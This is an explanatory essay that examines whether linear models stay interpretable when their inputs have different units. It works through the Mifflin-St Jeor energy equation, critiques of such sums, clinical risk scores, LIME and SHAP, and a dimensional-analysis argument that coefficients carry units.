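# Are linear models interpretable when their inputs are measured in different units?

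## What a linear model computes and why it is called interpretable

A linear model is a formula that predicts one quantity from several others. It multiplies each input by a fixed number, called a coefficient, and adds up the results. Lenders use linear models to score borrowers, and nutritionists use them to estimate how much energy a body needs. Part of their appeal is that people consider them interpretable, meaning roughly that a person can see from the formula how it makes a prediction.

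Boris Kovalerchuk, a computer scientist at Central Washington University, has argued with several co-authors that this description fails for most of the data on which people use linear models, because those data mix quantities of different kinds. A patient's record may hold blood pressure, cholesterol and temperature, and Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020) write in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations* that a sum of such quantities has little physical meaning. Whether they are right depends on what the formula does and on what people mean by "interpretable", which has more than one meaning.

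### The formula and an example

In symbols, a linear model with n inputs, or features, is

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Here y is the prediction, x₁ to xₙ are the features, and b₁ to bₙ are their coefficients. The intercept, b₀, is the prediction when every feature is zero. The usual way to find the coefficients is ordinary least squares, which takes a set of cases with known outcomes and minimizes the sum of the squared differences between predictions and outcomes. Statisticians call this linear regression.

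The Mifflin-St Jeor equation, which dates from 1990, is a linear model that estimates how much energy a person's body uses at rest. For men it reads:

kcal per day = 10 × body weight (kg) + 6.25 × height (cm) − 5 × age (years) + 5

For a 30-year-old man who weighs 70 kg and is 175 cm tall, weight contributes 700, height 1,093.75 and age −150. Adding the final 5 gives 1,648.75, or about 1,649 kcal a day.

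The numbers in the equation are not laws of physiology. The researchers who derived it measured the resting energy use of 498 healthy people between 19 and 78 years old, 251 of them men and 247 women, and a little under half of them obese. They then fitted a single linear model to the whole group:

kcal per day = 9.99 × body weight + 6.25 × height − 4.92 × age + 166 × sex − 161

In this version sex is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. Rounding the coefficients and setting sex to 1 gives the equation for men, with a constant of 166 − 161 = 5. For women the constant is −161. The unrounded model gives about 1,650 kcal for the same 70 kg man, less than 2 kcal from the rounded result. The fitted model explained 71 per cent of the variance in resting energy use among the people in the study, leaving 29 per cent unexplained.

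The same kind of sum can also sort cases into two classes. A case goes into class 1 if its sum is no greater than a chosen threshold T, and into class 2 otherwise. If a hospital kitchen sent the larger of two menus to every man whose estimate was above 1,600 kcal, the man in the example would get the larger menu. A sum used this way is called a linear discriminant function. Much of the criticism from Kovalerchuk's group concerns models of this type in which the classes are diagnoses.

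Logistic regression passes the sum through an S-shaped function that turns it into a probability between 0 and 1. Because this function always rises, a threshold on the probability is equivalent to a threshold on the sum, so doubts about the sum also apply to logistic regression. But a coefficient no longer represents a fixed change in the final output, because the curve is steeper in the middle than at its ends.

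### Units and dimensions

Body weight, height and age have different dimensions, namely mass, length and time. A unit, such as the kilogram or the pound, is a chosen measure for a dimension. Changing the unit changes the number but not the quantity, so a height of 175 cm is also 1.75 m, or about 69 inches, and no choice of unit turns a height into a mass. Features that all measure the same property are homogeneous. Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido (2023), in *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates*, give the examples of pixel brightness in an image and temperature readings from different moments. Features that measure different properties, such as the three in the Mifflin-St Jeor equation, are heterogeneous.

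### The case for interpretability

The belief that linear models are interpretable has practical consequences. According to Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), rates linear regression as highly interpretable in *Annexe 2*, its guide to common algorithms, because the model is linear and monotonic (as a feature rises, the prediction moves in only one direction). The ICO warns that having many features can make it less interpretable. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) calls linear regression the simplest inherently interpretable model. The physicists Sharma, Liu and colleagues are sceptical of the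 belief, which they trace in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) to the formula's additive structure, in which every feature appears to have its own coefficient.

A convenient list of the arguments comes from opponents. Huber and colleagues name five that they regard as typical:

1. A linear model has a simple structure.
2. That structure is easy to understand.
3. The output is easy to understand.
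4. The coefficient of a feature gives the mean change in the prediction when the feature rises by one unit.
5. Features with larger coefficients have more effect on the result.

They answer the first argument by saying that simplicity cannot be sufficient, since a model that rests on a spurious relationship can be just as simple as a sound one. They say the second and third depend on what "easy" and "understand" mean. Both replies seem fair, but they show only that the arguments are incomplete. Someone who defined understanding could revive the arguments.

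The fourth argument, unlike the first three, is algebraic. If the man's height rises from h to h + 1 centimetres while his body weight and age stay the same, the prediction changes by 6.25 × (h + 1) − 6.25 × h = 6.25, because every other term cancels. In any linear model, raising one feature by one unit while holding the others fixed changes the prediction by that feature's coefficient, however badly the model fits and whatever the units of its features. "Mean change" understates this result, since the prediction changes by the same amount for every man. But this is a fact about the formula, and it does not establish that a man who is a centimetre taller really burns 6.25 kcal more. It also assumes that one can sensibly change height while holding body weight fixed.

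The fifth argument goes well beyond algebra, and its supporters tend to hold it less firmly than the list suggests. Huber and colleagues cite the survey *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Karami and colleagues, 2020), whose paragraph on linear regression contains only the last two of the five arguments. The survey presents the fifth as something "reasonable to think" and immediately warns that effects are hard to interpret when features are on different scales. Other writers are less guarded. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) calls a linear model directly interpretable because each coefficient quantifies what its feature contributes. In the running example, 6.25 is larger than 5, but the first is per centimetre and the second is per year, and it is not obvious that comparing them shows whether height matters more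 than age.

Tim Räz (2024) offers a more careful defence from philosophy in *ML interpretability*, listing four properties to explain why linear models count as highly interpretable.

One way to understand a linear model is geometrical. The model corresponds to a hyperplane, which is a flat surface generalised to any number of dimensions. The full Mifflin-St Jeor equation can't be drawn because it would need four dimensions, but with age fixed at 30 it becomes a tilted plane over axes for body weight and height. The plane rises by 10 for each kilogram of weight and by 6.25 for each centimetre of height. Räz finds it implausible that a model should become wholly uninterpretable just because it has too many features to draw.

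Second, each parameter has an intuitive meaning because it directly determines how strongly its feature affects the prediction. In a deep neural network, which passes its inputs through many layers of computation, the relation between a single parameter and the output is much harder to trace.

The third property is additivity, which means the prediction is the sum of separate contributions. Features do not interact, so ten more kilograms add 100 kcal to the estimate whether the man is short or tall.

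Fourth, the same change in a feature always changes the output by the same amount. Going from 70 to 71 kg adds 10 kcal, and so does going from 120 to 121 kg. Only linear models have this property. A generalised additive model replaces each product in the sum with a curve, so it is still additive but no longer has constant slopes.

The fourth property allows what Räz calls local-to-global inference. Suppose someone can use a calculator that applies the equation for men but cannot see the equation, and knows only that it is linear. Entering 70 kg, 175 cm and 30 years returns 1,648.75. If one input is changed at a time, 71 kg returns 1,658.75, 176 cm returns 1,655 and 31 years returns 1,643.75. The differences from the first answer are 10, 6.25 and −5, which are the three coefficients, and the intercept follows by subtraction. These four entries are enough to work out the calculator's answer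 for any man. The same inference fails for a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions and assigns one prediction to each resulting group, so its behaviour in one region is no guide to its behaviour in the next.

None of these four properties requires the features to have the same units. The plane is flat and its slopes are constant whether one axis is in kilograms and the other in centimetres, or both are in degrees. An objection to mixed units therefore has to rely on a different idea of interpretability.

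### What "interpretable" can mean

Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, complained that papers kept calling models interpretable without defining the term, and he separated several ideas that the word covered. The two most relevant here are simulatability and decomposability. A model is simulatable to the extent that a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation by hand in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton also describes algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training procedure. Least squares does well by this standard because it provably reaches a unique solution, provided that no feature is an exact linear combination of the others.

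After distinguishing these terms, Lipton doubted that linear models are inherently interpretable. A linear model is no longer simulatable once it has too many features. A person can calculate the Mifflin-St Jeor sum by hand, but no one could do the same for a model with ten thousand features. Lipton pointed out that such a model, like a long rule list or a deep decision tree, could be less transparent than a compact neural network. A linear model is no longer decomposable when earlier processing has made its features hard to understand, and linear models often need such features to match the accuracy of more complex models.

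Lipton urged caution even with plain features, because coefficients can depend heavily on which other features are in the model. In his example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. The Mifflin-St Jeor data contain a milder case. The coefficient for body weight was 15.1 kcal per kilogram when weight was the only feature, but 9.99 when the model also included height, age and sex, although the people were the same.

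Räz accepts the substance of these points but disputes their relevance. On size, he replies that every kind of model gets harder to grasp as features are added, so interpretability is best treated as a matter of degree. On fragile coefficients, he distinguishes understanding a model from using it to understand something about the world. Someone who understands the Mifflin-St Jeor equation in the first sense knows what it returns for any man and how the result changes with the inputs. Using the equation to understand metabolism means learning something true about bodies from it, and the choice of features matters a great deal for that. Räz confines himself to the first sense, which he calls functional interpretability. He argues that it comes first because, without some idea of what a model predicts, nobody can ask why its predictions match the world or challenge a prediction that affects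 them.

That concept is clear but narrow. A doctor or a physicist usually also wants the second kind of understanding, which requires more than a readable formula. Sharma and colleagues set two conditions for reading coefficients physically. The coefficients should hardly change when the model is refitted to new data from the same source, and their signs and sizes should make physical sense, so that similar features do not receive large coefficients of opposite sign. A linear model can fail both conditions and still have all four of Räz's properties. Writers who do not distinguish the two senses can seem to contradict themselves. For example, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, count linear models as inherently interpretable and call their interpretation straightforward, then observe that it is complicated in most practical settings, because features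 are correlated or lack an evident meaning, or because preprocessing has changed their dimension or unit.

Kovalerchuk's group accepts that people can do the arithmetic. Huber and colleagues grant that anybody can compute the output of a linear model, but object that this is no use to the expert who must act on the result. In Lipton's terms, they concede simulatability, at least for small models, and dispute decomposability. The inputs of the Mifflin-St Jeor equation easily pass the test of decomposability, because everyone knows what a height is. The coefficients arguably pass too, given the fourth argument on the list. The remaining question is whether the calculation passes, when it adds 700 from a man's body weight to 1,093.75 from his height.

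## The argument that a sum of unlike quantities explains nothing

Kovalerchuk and his co-authors argue that a linear model's calculation explains nothing when its inputs have different units, because adding unlike quantities yields a number for which experts in the field have no concept. Their argument depends on a particular view of what it takes to explain a model.

### Explained, explainable and quasi-explainable

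Kovalerchuk and colleagues grade models by whether a domain expert, such as an oncologist, understands and accepts them. They call a model explained if the expert accepts it because there is evidence that it is accurate enough and it agrees with knowledge from outside the data set. They call it explainable if the expert understands it and can apply it to new cases but does not yet regard it as consistent with that knowledge. They call it quasi-explainable if its explanation contains terms foreign to the field, such as distances, hidden layers and coefficients.

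They illustrate the middle grade with a rule: if x₁ > 5 and x₂ < 7 and x₃ > 10, the case belongs to class 1. A doctor who knows what the three measurements are can read and apply this rule without knowing why it works. Similarly, Kepler's laws fitted the planets' orbits before physics could explain them.

Kovalerchuk and colleagues also define an explainable model as one presented only in terms that have a meaning in the field. This definition differs from their first, although they treat the two as equivalent. A nutritionist understands the Mifflin-St Jeor equation and can apply it to a new patient, so the equation is at least explainable by the first definition. It is quasi-explainable by the second because it contains coefficients, and the argument against linear models depends on the second definition.

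### The argument step by step

None of the papers sets the argument out formally, but it comes to this:

1. A statement explains a model to a field only if all its terms already have a meaning in that field.
2. Any explanation of a linear model's prediction has to refer to the sum that the model computes.
3. If the features measure different properties, that sum has no meaning in the field.
4. So an explanation of a linear model with heterogeneous features is only a quasi-explanation.
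5. Most data sets in machine learning have heterogeneous features.

The conclusion is that linear models are interpretable only under some conditions, and that for most data they are not interpretable in the sense that matters to the expert.

In support of step 3, Kovalerchuk and colleagues observe that the sum of blood pressure and temperature is not part of medical language. Kovalerchuk and McCoy (2022) make the point most briefly in *Explainable Mixed Data Representation and Lossless Visualization Toolkit for Knowledge Discovery*, where they say that 3 kg + 5 m has no meaning. They also turn step 1 into a design rule that every internal operation of an algorithm must be interpretable, which they admit is a very strong limitation.

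### The examples

Huber and colleagues imagine a rule that diagnoses cancer whenever

0.3 × size (mm²) + 0.4 × shape measure + 0.5 × growth since the last test (%) > 10

A tumour of 10 mm² with a shape measure of 5 and growth of 12 per cent scores 3 + 2 + 6 = 11, so the rule returns "cancer". They ask whether anyone would undergo surgery on that basis, even if the rule were 100 per cent accurate on the available data.

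Probably few people would, but addition may have little to do with their reluctance. A rule such as "if the size is above 8 and the growth above 10, then cancer" contains no sum, and a surgeon who didn't know why it worked would have the same reason to hesitate. By Kovalerchuk's own definitions, both rules lack the second ground for acceptance, which is agreement with medical knowledge.

The tumour rule also counts against step 2. If the same tumour had grown by 9 per cent instead of 12, the score would have been 9.5 and the result "no cancer". A doctor can therefore tell the patient, using only the terms of oncology, that growth of 12 per cent was enough for the diagnosis and 9 per cent would not have been. This explanation leaves out why growth and size should trade off at this rate, but so does the full formula.

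Trade-offs matter more in their second example, 5(blood pressure) + 3(body temperature) + 7(BMI), which they imagine being used for diagnosis and treatment. A patient with a systolic pressure of 120, a temperature of 37 °C and a BMI of 25 scores 600 + 111 + 175 = 886, a number that corresponds to nothing a doctor knows. A second patient with the same temperature, a pressure of 113 and a BMI of 30 also scores 886, because the lower pressure subtracts 5 × 7 = 35 and the higher BMI adds 7 × 5 = 35. The formula therefore treats the two as equally ill, and a doctor may well know that they are not. That is a good medical objection to whether the formula is right, but the doctor could raise it only after understanding what the formula implies.

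BMI is an odd choice for this example because it already combines two unlike quantities, dividing body weight in kilograms by the square of height in metres, and doctors use it every day. Kovalerchuk could fairly reply that physics routinely divides unlike quantities, as in metres per second, but never adds them. Still, BMI entered medical language as a formula and became a concept through use.

Huber and colleagues write that three apples and four oranges are neither seven apples nor seven oranges, but they are seven fruits. A sum of unlike things makes sense once a category covers both, but it is difficult to find one for blood pressure and temperature that keeps a medical meaning. This is a significant concession because it makes the objection depend on whether a common category exists in each case. For the Mifflin-St Jeor equation, energy per day is an obvious candidate.

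The hardest case that Huber and colleagues raise involves two quantities with the same unit. Systolic pressure is the pressure in the arteries while the heart is pumping, and diastolic pressure is the pressure between beats. Both are measured in millimetres of mercury, yet they call the meaning of a weighted sum of the two "at least unclear". Medicine has names for two such sums. Systolic minus diastolic, with coefficients of 1 and −1, is the pulse pressure. One third of the systolic plus two thirds of the diastolic is the usual estimate of mean arterial pressure, the average over a whole heartbeat. For a reading of 120 over 80, these come to 40 and about 93. Coefficients of 0.7 and 0.1 would give 92, but that sum has no medical name. So a shared unit does not guarantee that a sum has a meaning. Here the meaning depends on the coefficients, and a model fitted to data will seldom produce the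 coefficients of a quantity that the field has already named.

### How far the claim goes

Huber and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion than some of their rhetoric suggests. They deny that linear models are *unconditionally* interpretable, but they allow that models of homogeneous features, such as pixels, can be, though even there they warn about correlated features. One uninterpretable linear model is enough to establish this conclusion, and a defender such as Räz, who treats interpretability as a matter of degree, need not reject it.

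The wording of this argument varies between papers. Kovalerchuk and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a sum of heterogeneous features can be "at best" a quasi-explanation, while Huber and colleagues wrote that it can be a quasi-explanation but hardly a true one. Kovalerchuk and McCoy were blunter in 2022, calling linear models non-interpretable for data of different modalities, their word for physical kinds. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Categorical and Mixed Data with Lossless Visualization*, Kovalerchuk and McCoy (2023) described the affected data as having different modalities "and with mutual dependencies", but it is unclear whether the dependencies are a second condition. Kovalerchuk and colleagues say they do not want to stop work on models that have only quasi-explanations, which can make sense to data scientists, but they do not accept such explanations as the final goal.

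The group has kept to this position. Snyder, Gallagher and Kovalerchuk (2025), in *Fully Explainable Classification Models Using Hyperblocks*, complain that linear discriminant functions and several other classifiers often compress heterogeneous attributes into an abstract numerical space, which obscures the differences between them. Their illustration is a made-up formula for heart disease:

0.5 × body weight / (1.3 × age + 2.1 × smoking status) − 9.04 × cholesterol

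This formula divides one feature by a sum of two others, so it is not a linear model. They now object that a cardiologist with no background in mathematics or machine learning could not check the formula against medical knowledge, which concerns the reader's training as much as the meaning of sums. They also use linear coefficients themselves. To find attributes it can drop from a rule, their algorithm goes through them in an order set by the coefficients of a linear discriminant function, after scaling every attribute to run from 0 to 1. They stress that this function does not classify anything, but the ordering would be pointless if the coefficients carried no information about which attributes matter.

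Kovalerchuk and Fegley (2025) raise a different objection to sums in *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination*, a paper about recording how experts make decisions. They argue that a weighted sum cannot, in general, represent how an expert combines factors. Their factors are answers to yes-or-no questions, so the objection does not depend on units. The general claim is correct, as a small example proves. Suppose an expert approves a project if conditions 1 and 2 hold, or if 3 and 4 hold, but rejects it if only 1 and 3 hold or only 2 and 4. A weighted sum that reproduced these decisions would need b₁ + b₂ and b₃ + b₄ each to be at least the threshold T, so the four coefficients would total at least 2T. It would also need b₁ + b₃ and b₂ + b₄ each to be less than T, so the same four would total less than 2T, which is a contradiction.

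A weighted sum is enough for Kovalerchuk and Fegley's own worked example, in which an expert uses seven yes-or-no factors to judge whether a team should write a grant proposal. The expert rejects a proposal that fails only on alignment with the funding call, but accepts one that fails only on organisational readiness and finance. A sum that gives 10 points for alignment, 3 for compliance and 1 for each of the other five factors, with a threshold of 14, reproduces all four verdicts they report. The large coefficient on alignment captures the expert's view that this condition is non-negotiable.

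### Whether the sum needs a name

The weakest step is the first, that an explanation may use only terms the field already has. Kovalerchuk and colleagues leave open how far an explanation can include terms from outside the field and still be useful. They also endorse a test of comprehensibility by Stephen Muggleton and co-workers that does not mention vocabulary. It measures how accurately people can use a model on new cases after studying it briefly. Someone who had memorised the three coefficients of the tumour rule could do well on that test without having a name for the total.

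Medical risk scores, many of which are sums, provide a better test. In 1953 the American anaesthetist Virginia Apgar published a score for newborn babies that gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. The total runs from 0 to 10, and 7 or more is reassuring. Before that, obstetrics had no concept of heart rate plus skin colour. Today "an Apgar of nine" is ordinary obstetric language. The first premise implies that the score was a quasi-explanation in 1953 and is an explanation now, although the arithmetic is the same. The premise therefore tracks the history of a term and does not show whether a sum can inform a doctor.

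A defender could answer that the Apgar score never adds beats per minute to a colour. The midwife first judges how the baby is doing on each sign and then adds the judgements, much as one counts apples and oranges as fruit. This is a real difference from the tumour rule, which multiplies the raw measurements and adds the results. But somebody still had to decide that a slow heartbeat and blue hands and feet should each lower the score by one point, and such decisions weight the signs as coefficients would.

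Cardiologists use a score called CHA₂DS₂-VASc to estimate the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, vascular disease, being aged 65 to 74 and being female, and two points each for an earlier stroke and being 75 or older. A 76-year-old woman with diabetes scores 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Doctors compare the total with a threshold when they decide whether to prescribe anti-clotting drugs, which can prevent a stroke but can also cause serious bleeding. Huber and colleagues ask how many doctors would make life-critical decisions on the basis of such sums, and a great many do so with this score. Doctors can interpret the total because researchers have followed patients and recorded how often strokes occur at each score.

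Kovalerchuk's group comes close to accepting scores of this kind. The classifier of Snyder and colleagues consists of rules that set a minimum and a maximum for each attribute. When a new case falls outside every rule, the program counts the attributes on which the case is close enough to each known case, then classifies it by a vote among the most similar known cases. Each matching attribute counts equally, whatever it measures. Kovalerchuk and McCoy's 2023 classification of data types gives a reason to allow this, because it puts counts in the strongest type, the one that permits the most arithmetic. A clinical score with one point per risk factor is also a count. The two points for an earlier stroke go beyond counting and have to be justified by evidence about strokes.

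Researchers who reject this argument build such scores on purpose. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (2014) uses integer programming, a technique for optimising over whole numbers, to find linear classifiers with simple coefficients. According to the paper, people accept such models more readily because they are easy to explain and troubleshoot. It acknowledges that the standard methods for linear classification were not designed for interpretation, and that correlated inputs often give coefficients a sign that experts reject.

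*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) helps to locate the disagreement by distinguishing faithful explanations, which accurately describe how the model reaches its output, from plausible ones, which fit the user's understanding of the model. Rizzo and colleagues were not replying to Kovalerchuk, but they too call it misleading to describe linear regression as intrinsically interpretable. They have no doubt that reading a linear model through its coefficients is faithful, provided that someone has first put the features on a common scale, but a non-expert may not find that reading plausible.

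Kovalerchuk's complaint is about plausibility. "The total was 11 and the limit is 10" is a faithful account of the tumour rule, but it may explain nothing to a surgeon. Sokol and Vogt similarly claim, in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for explainability. This part of the argument holds, but the sum doesn't need a name to be meaningful. If hospital records showed that four in five tumours with a total of 11 were malignant, the surgeon would know what 11 meant, just as a cardiologist knows what a score of 4 means.

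Even physicists, who are strict about dimensions, do not require the sum to have a name. *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics* (2025), a study of glass-forming materials, treats linear regression as a strong case for physical interpretability. The study requires stable coefficients and few variables, each with a clear physical meaning.

### Additive models, LIME and SHAP

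Huber and colleagues apply the argument widely, starting with generalised additive models, which use curves in place of products but still add up the results. They see the same mistake there of equating interpretability with simplicity. The extension itself is sound, because whether it is meaningful to add 700 for body weight to 1,093.75 for height does not depend on whether the numbers come from products or curves.

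They also want to limit the unconditional use of LIME and SHAP, the two most popular methods for explaining the predictions of complex models, because both are built on linear models. LIME explains one prediction at a time. According to *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), it generates artificial cases around a patient's values and obtains the complex model's prediction for each. It then fits a linear model with few features to these predictions, giving more weight to cases closer to the patient's values, and uses the linear model's coefficients as the explanation.

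SHAP divides a single prediction among the features. To find body weight's share, it compares predictions with and without it for every combination of the other features, and averages the differences according to a fixed formula. The shares plus a baseline add up exactly to the prediction (*From XAI to Stories*, 2026). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) shows that one version of SHAP is LIME with a particular formula for the influence of each artificial case and no penalty for complexity.

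The objection mostly doesn't apply to SHAP, because SHAP does not add measurements. Each share is an average of differences between predictions, so it has the same unit as the prediction. The Mifflin-St Jeor equation gives 1,648.75 kcal per day for the 30-year-old man of 70 kg and 175 cm, and 1,717.5 for a baseline man of 40 who weighs 80 kg and is 178 cm tall. If the calculation treats the features as independent, the shares, all in kcal per day, are −100 for body weight, −18.75 for height and +50 for age, which add up to the difference of −68.75. LIME can work in the same way, with inputs that record only whether each feature keeps its actual value.

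The objection applies more strongly to how LIME measures distance. If LIME uses raw measurements to determine which artificial cases are near the patient, it must combine kilograms, centimetres and years into one distance. Snyder and colleagues make this criticism of distance-based classifiers, in which a large difference in an unimportant attribute can override the attributes that matter. Other criticisms do not concern units. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), linear approximations fail to capture how variables depend on one another, and *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* warns that LIME's results vary with how it generates the artificial cases.

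The shares that SHAP produces are only as meaningful as the output they divide. For the tumour rule, with a baseline tumour of 8 mm², a shape measure of 5 and growth of 6 per cent, SHAP would attribute 0.6 points of the difference in score to size and 3 points to growth. A doctor who does not know what a score of 11 means will not know what those 3 points mean. The energy equation does not have this problem, because its output and every share of it are in kilocalories per day.

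## Whether coefficients with units make the sum legitimate

One reply to this argument is that the Mifflin-St Jeor equation never adds kilograms to centimetres, because its coefficients have units too. The weight coefficient is 10 kilocalories (kcal) per day for each kilogram, so multiplying it by 70 kg cancels the kilograms and leaves 700 kcal per day. The height coefficient is 6.25 kcal per day for each centimetre, which gives 1,093.75 kcal per day at 175 cm. The age coefficient is −5 kcal per day for each year, which gives −150 kcal per day at age 30, and the constant is 5 kcal per day. All four terms are therefore in kilocalories per day, and so is their sum.

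People seldom write down the units of coefficients, so this is easy to miss. *A new predictive equation for resting energy expenditure in healthy individuals* (Mifflin, St Jeor and colleagues, 1990) gave units for body weight, height and age but not for their coefficients. Huber and colleagues' tumour rule likewise multiplies a size in square millimetres by 0.3, with no units on the 0.3. The reply is older than the objection, since *Dimensional Analysis and the Interpretation of Regression Coefficients* (1972) had already used dimensional analysis, a method from physics, to interpret regressions in business finance.

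### The rule for adding quantities

In *Dimensionless machine learning*, Villar, Yao and colleagues (2022) state the rule for addition formally. They write each unit as a list of exponents of base units. With kilograms, metres and seconds as the base, body weight is (1, 0, 0), height is (0, 1, 0) and age is (0, 0, 1). Energy per day has the same dimension as the watt, which is kg·m²/s³, so its list is (1, 2, −3). Multiplying two quantities adds their lists. Two quantities can be added only if their lists are identical.

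The Mifflin-St Jeor equation obeys this rule:

| Term | Feature | Coefficient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 2, −3) | (1, 2, −3) |
| Height | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, −3) | (1, 2, −3) |
| Age | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 2, −4) | (1, 2, −3) |
| Constant | none | (1, 2, −3) | (1, 2, −3) |

The constant needs a unit as much as the coefficients do. Lee, Zidek and Heckman (2020), in *Dimensional Analysis in Statistical Modelling*, show what happens without one. Two statisticians fit the model length = 1 + θ × time to the same measurements, which average 1 foot after one hour and 3 feet after two hours, with equally many at each time. They estimate only θ and keep the 1 fixed. The statistician who works in feet predicts 1.8 feet after one hour, or 21.6 inches. The one who works in inches predicts 17.2 inches. They disagree because the 1 means a foot to one and an inch to the other.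 If both had written "1 foot", the second would have used 12 in place of 1 and also predicted 21.6 inches.

Removing the units also satisfies the rule. Lee and colleagues quote an anonymous reviewer as saying that statisticians generally keep only the numeric part of their data, which amounts to dividing each measurement by its own unit. Body weight then becomes 70 kg ÷ 1 kg = 70, a pure number that can be added to other pure numbers. But the equation is now correct only if its users remember which units to divide by. Someone who entered the same weight in pounds, 154, would get 1,540 for the body weight term instead of 700, and nothing in the formula would reveal the mistake.

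### Why a change of units leaves predictions alone

If coefficients have units, converting a feature to a new unit should convert its coefficient too and leave the prediction unchanged. For ordinary least squares, this is a theorem with a short proof.

Let X be a table with one row for each person and one column for each feature, plus a column of ones for the intercept. Let y be the list of measured outcomes and b the list of coefficients, so that the predictions are Xb. Least squares chooses the b that minimizes the sum of squared errors, ‖y − Xb‖².

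Changing units multiplies each column of X by a conversion factor. Put these factors on the diagonal of a matrix D that is zero everywhere else, with a 1 for the column of ones. The new table is XD. For any coefficients b,

(XD)(D⁻¹b) = Xb

so the coefficients D⁻¹b give exactly the same predictions on the new table as b gave on the old one. This works in both directions, which means that the two tables allow the same sets of predictions and have the same smallest error. If b was the best choice before, D⁻¹b is the best choice now. The standard formula for the solution, b = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, confirms it:

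(DXᵀXD)⁻¹DXᵀy = D⁻¹(XᵀX)⁻¹D⁻¹DXᵀy = D⁻¹b

Converting height from centimetres to metres multiplies the height column by 0.01, so the coefficient becomes 6.25 ÷ 0.01 = 625 kcal per day for each metre. The height term for a man of 1.75 m is still 625 × 1.75 = 1,093.75 kcal per day. Converting body weight from kilograms to pounds lowers its coefficient to about 4.54, and a weight of 154.3 pounds still contributes 700 kcal per day.

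The proof covers ordinary least squares but not every way of fitting a linear model. Some methods penalize large coefficients, and they penalize a coefficient of 625 far more than one of 6.25, so the choice of unit can change their predictions. With ordinary least squares, changing the units changes the coefficients but not the predictions. The change in coefficients may still be a reason not to rank features by them.

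### Coefficients as exchange rates

Dividing one coefficient by another removes the unit of the outcome. In the equation for men,

10 kcal per day per kg ÷ 6.25 kcal per day per cm = 1.6 cm per kg

so one kilogram counts as much as 1.6 centimetres. A man of 71 kg and 173.4 cm gets 710 + 1,083.75 = 1,793.75 from these two terms, exactly as much as a man of 70 kg and 175 cm. One kilogram also offsets two years of age.

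A shopping bill works the same way. A price per kilogram and a price per litre convert three kilograms of apples and two litres of milk into amounts of money, which can be added even though kilograms and litres can't. Huber and colleagues looked for a category that would cover both blood pressure and temperature, as "fruit" covers apples and oranges. A linear model needs no such category. Body weight and height only need to be related to energy use, just as apples and milk only need to have a price.

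An expert can also dispute the exchange rates. In the tumour rule, one percentage point of growth counts as much as about 1.67 mm² of size (0.5 ÷ 0.3). An oncologist can judge whether that is reasonable without having an opinion on what a score of 11 means.

A linear model makes the substantial assumption that each rate is the same for everybody. Lee and colleagues argue that quantities with a true zero, such as mass, should be compared by ratio. In their example, a warehouse that loses 100 kg of stock has lost 0.1 per cent if it held 100,000 kg and two thirds if it held 150 kg. In the Mifflin-St Jeor equation, every kilogram adds the same 10 kcal, however much the person already weighs. Livingston and Kohlstadt found in *Simplified resting metabolic rate-predicting formulas for normal-sized and obese individuals* (2005) that a power of body weight can also give reasonable estimates, though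 the best ones still needed an age term and separate formulas for men and women. Their formulas use an exponent of about 0.43, so a kilogram adds roughly a quarter less at 120 kg than at 70 kg.

### Where the constants come from

Any linear model can satisfy the rule for addition, because each coefficient can be given the unit of the outcome divided by the unit of its feature. Each product then has the unit of the outcome. Even a model that predicted energy use from shoe size and house number would satisfy the rule.

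The rule does exclude some other kinds of model. Lee and colleagues discuss a Canadian model of how lumber breaks under load, which raises a stress in pounds per square inch to a power that varies randomly from one piece of wood to the next. The unit of the result therefore varies randomly too, and no fixed unit for the coefficient can compensate. Linear models avoid this problem because each feature appears only once, multiplied by a coefficient whose unit is not fixed in advance.

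Villar and colleagues do not allow this freedom. Their method builds only combinations of the inputs in which the units cancel, and the user has to supply every physical constant that matters. They illustrate this limitation with the light that a hot, perfectly absorbing body gives off. The inputs are the wavelength λ, the temperature T, the speed of light c and Boltzmann's constant k, which links temperature to energy. The only product of these with the unit of the intensity they want to predict is ckT/λ⁴, so the method can return only a multiple of it. That formula fits the data at long wavelengths and fails at short ones. Max Planck solved the problem around 1900 by introducing a new constant, h, with the dimension of energy times time. Villar and colleagues acknowledge that their method could not have discovered it.

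A linear regression introduces a new constant of this kind for every feature. Planck's constant became established in physics because it later turned up elsewhere, such as in the spectrum of hydrogen, but nobody has found another use for 6.25 kcal per day per centimetre. Shen and Lin (2018) point out that when data conflict with dimensional constraints, the cause may be a missing physical quantity or constant. A linear regression can't produce such a conflict, because its coefficients take whatever units are needed, so the analyst gets no warning that something may be missing.

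The Mifflin-St Jeor equation does seem to be missing something, namely fat-free mass, which is everything in the body except fat. Mifflin and colleagues found that it was the best single predictor of resting energy use, explaining 64 per cent of the variance, against 56 per cent for body weight. At a given body weight, a taller man probably carries less fat, so height may be useful largely as a stand-in for fat-free mass.

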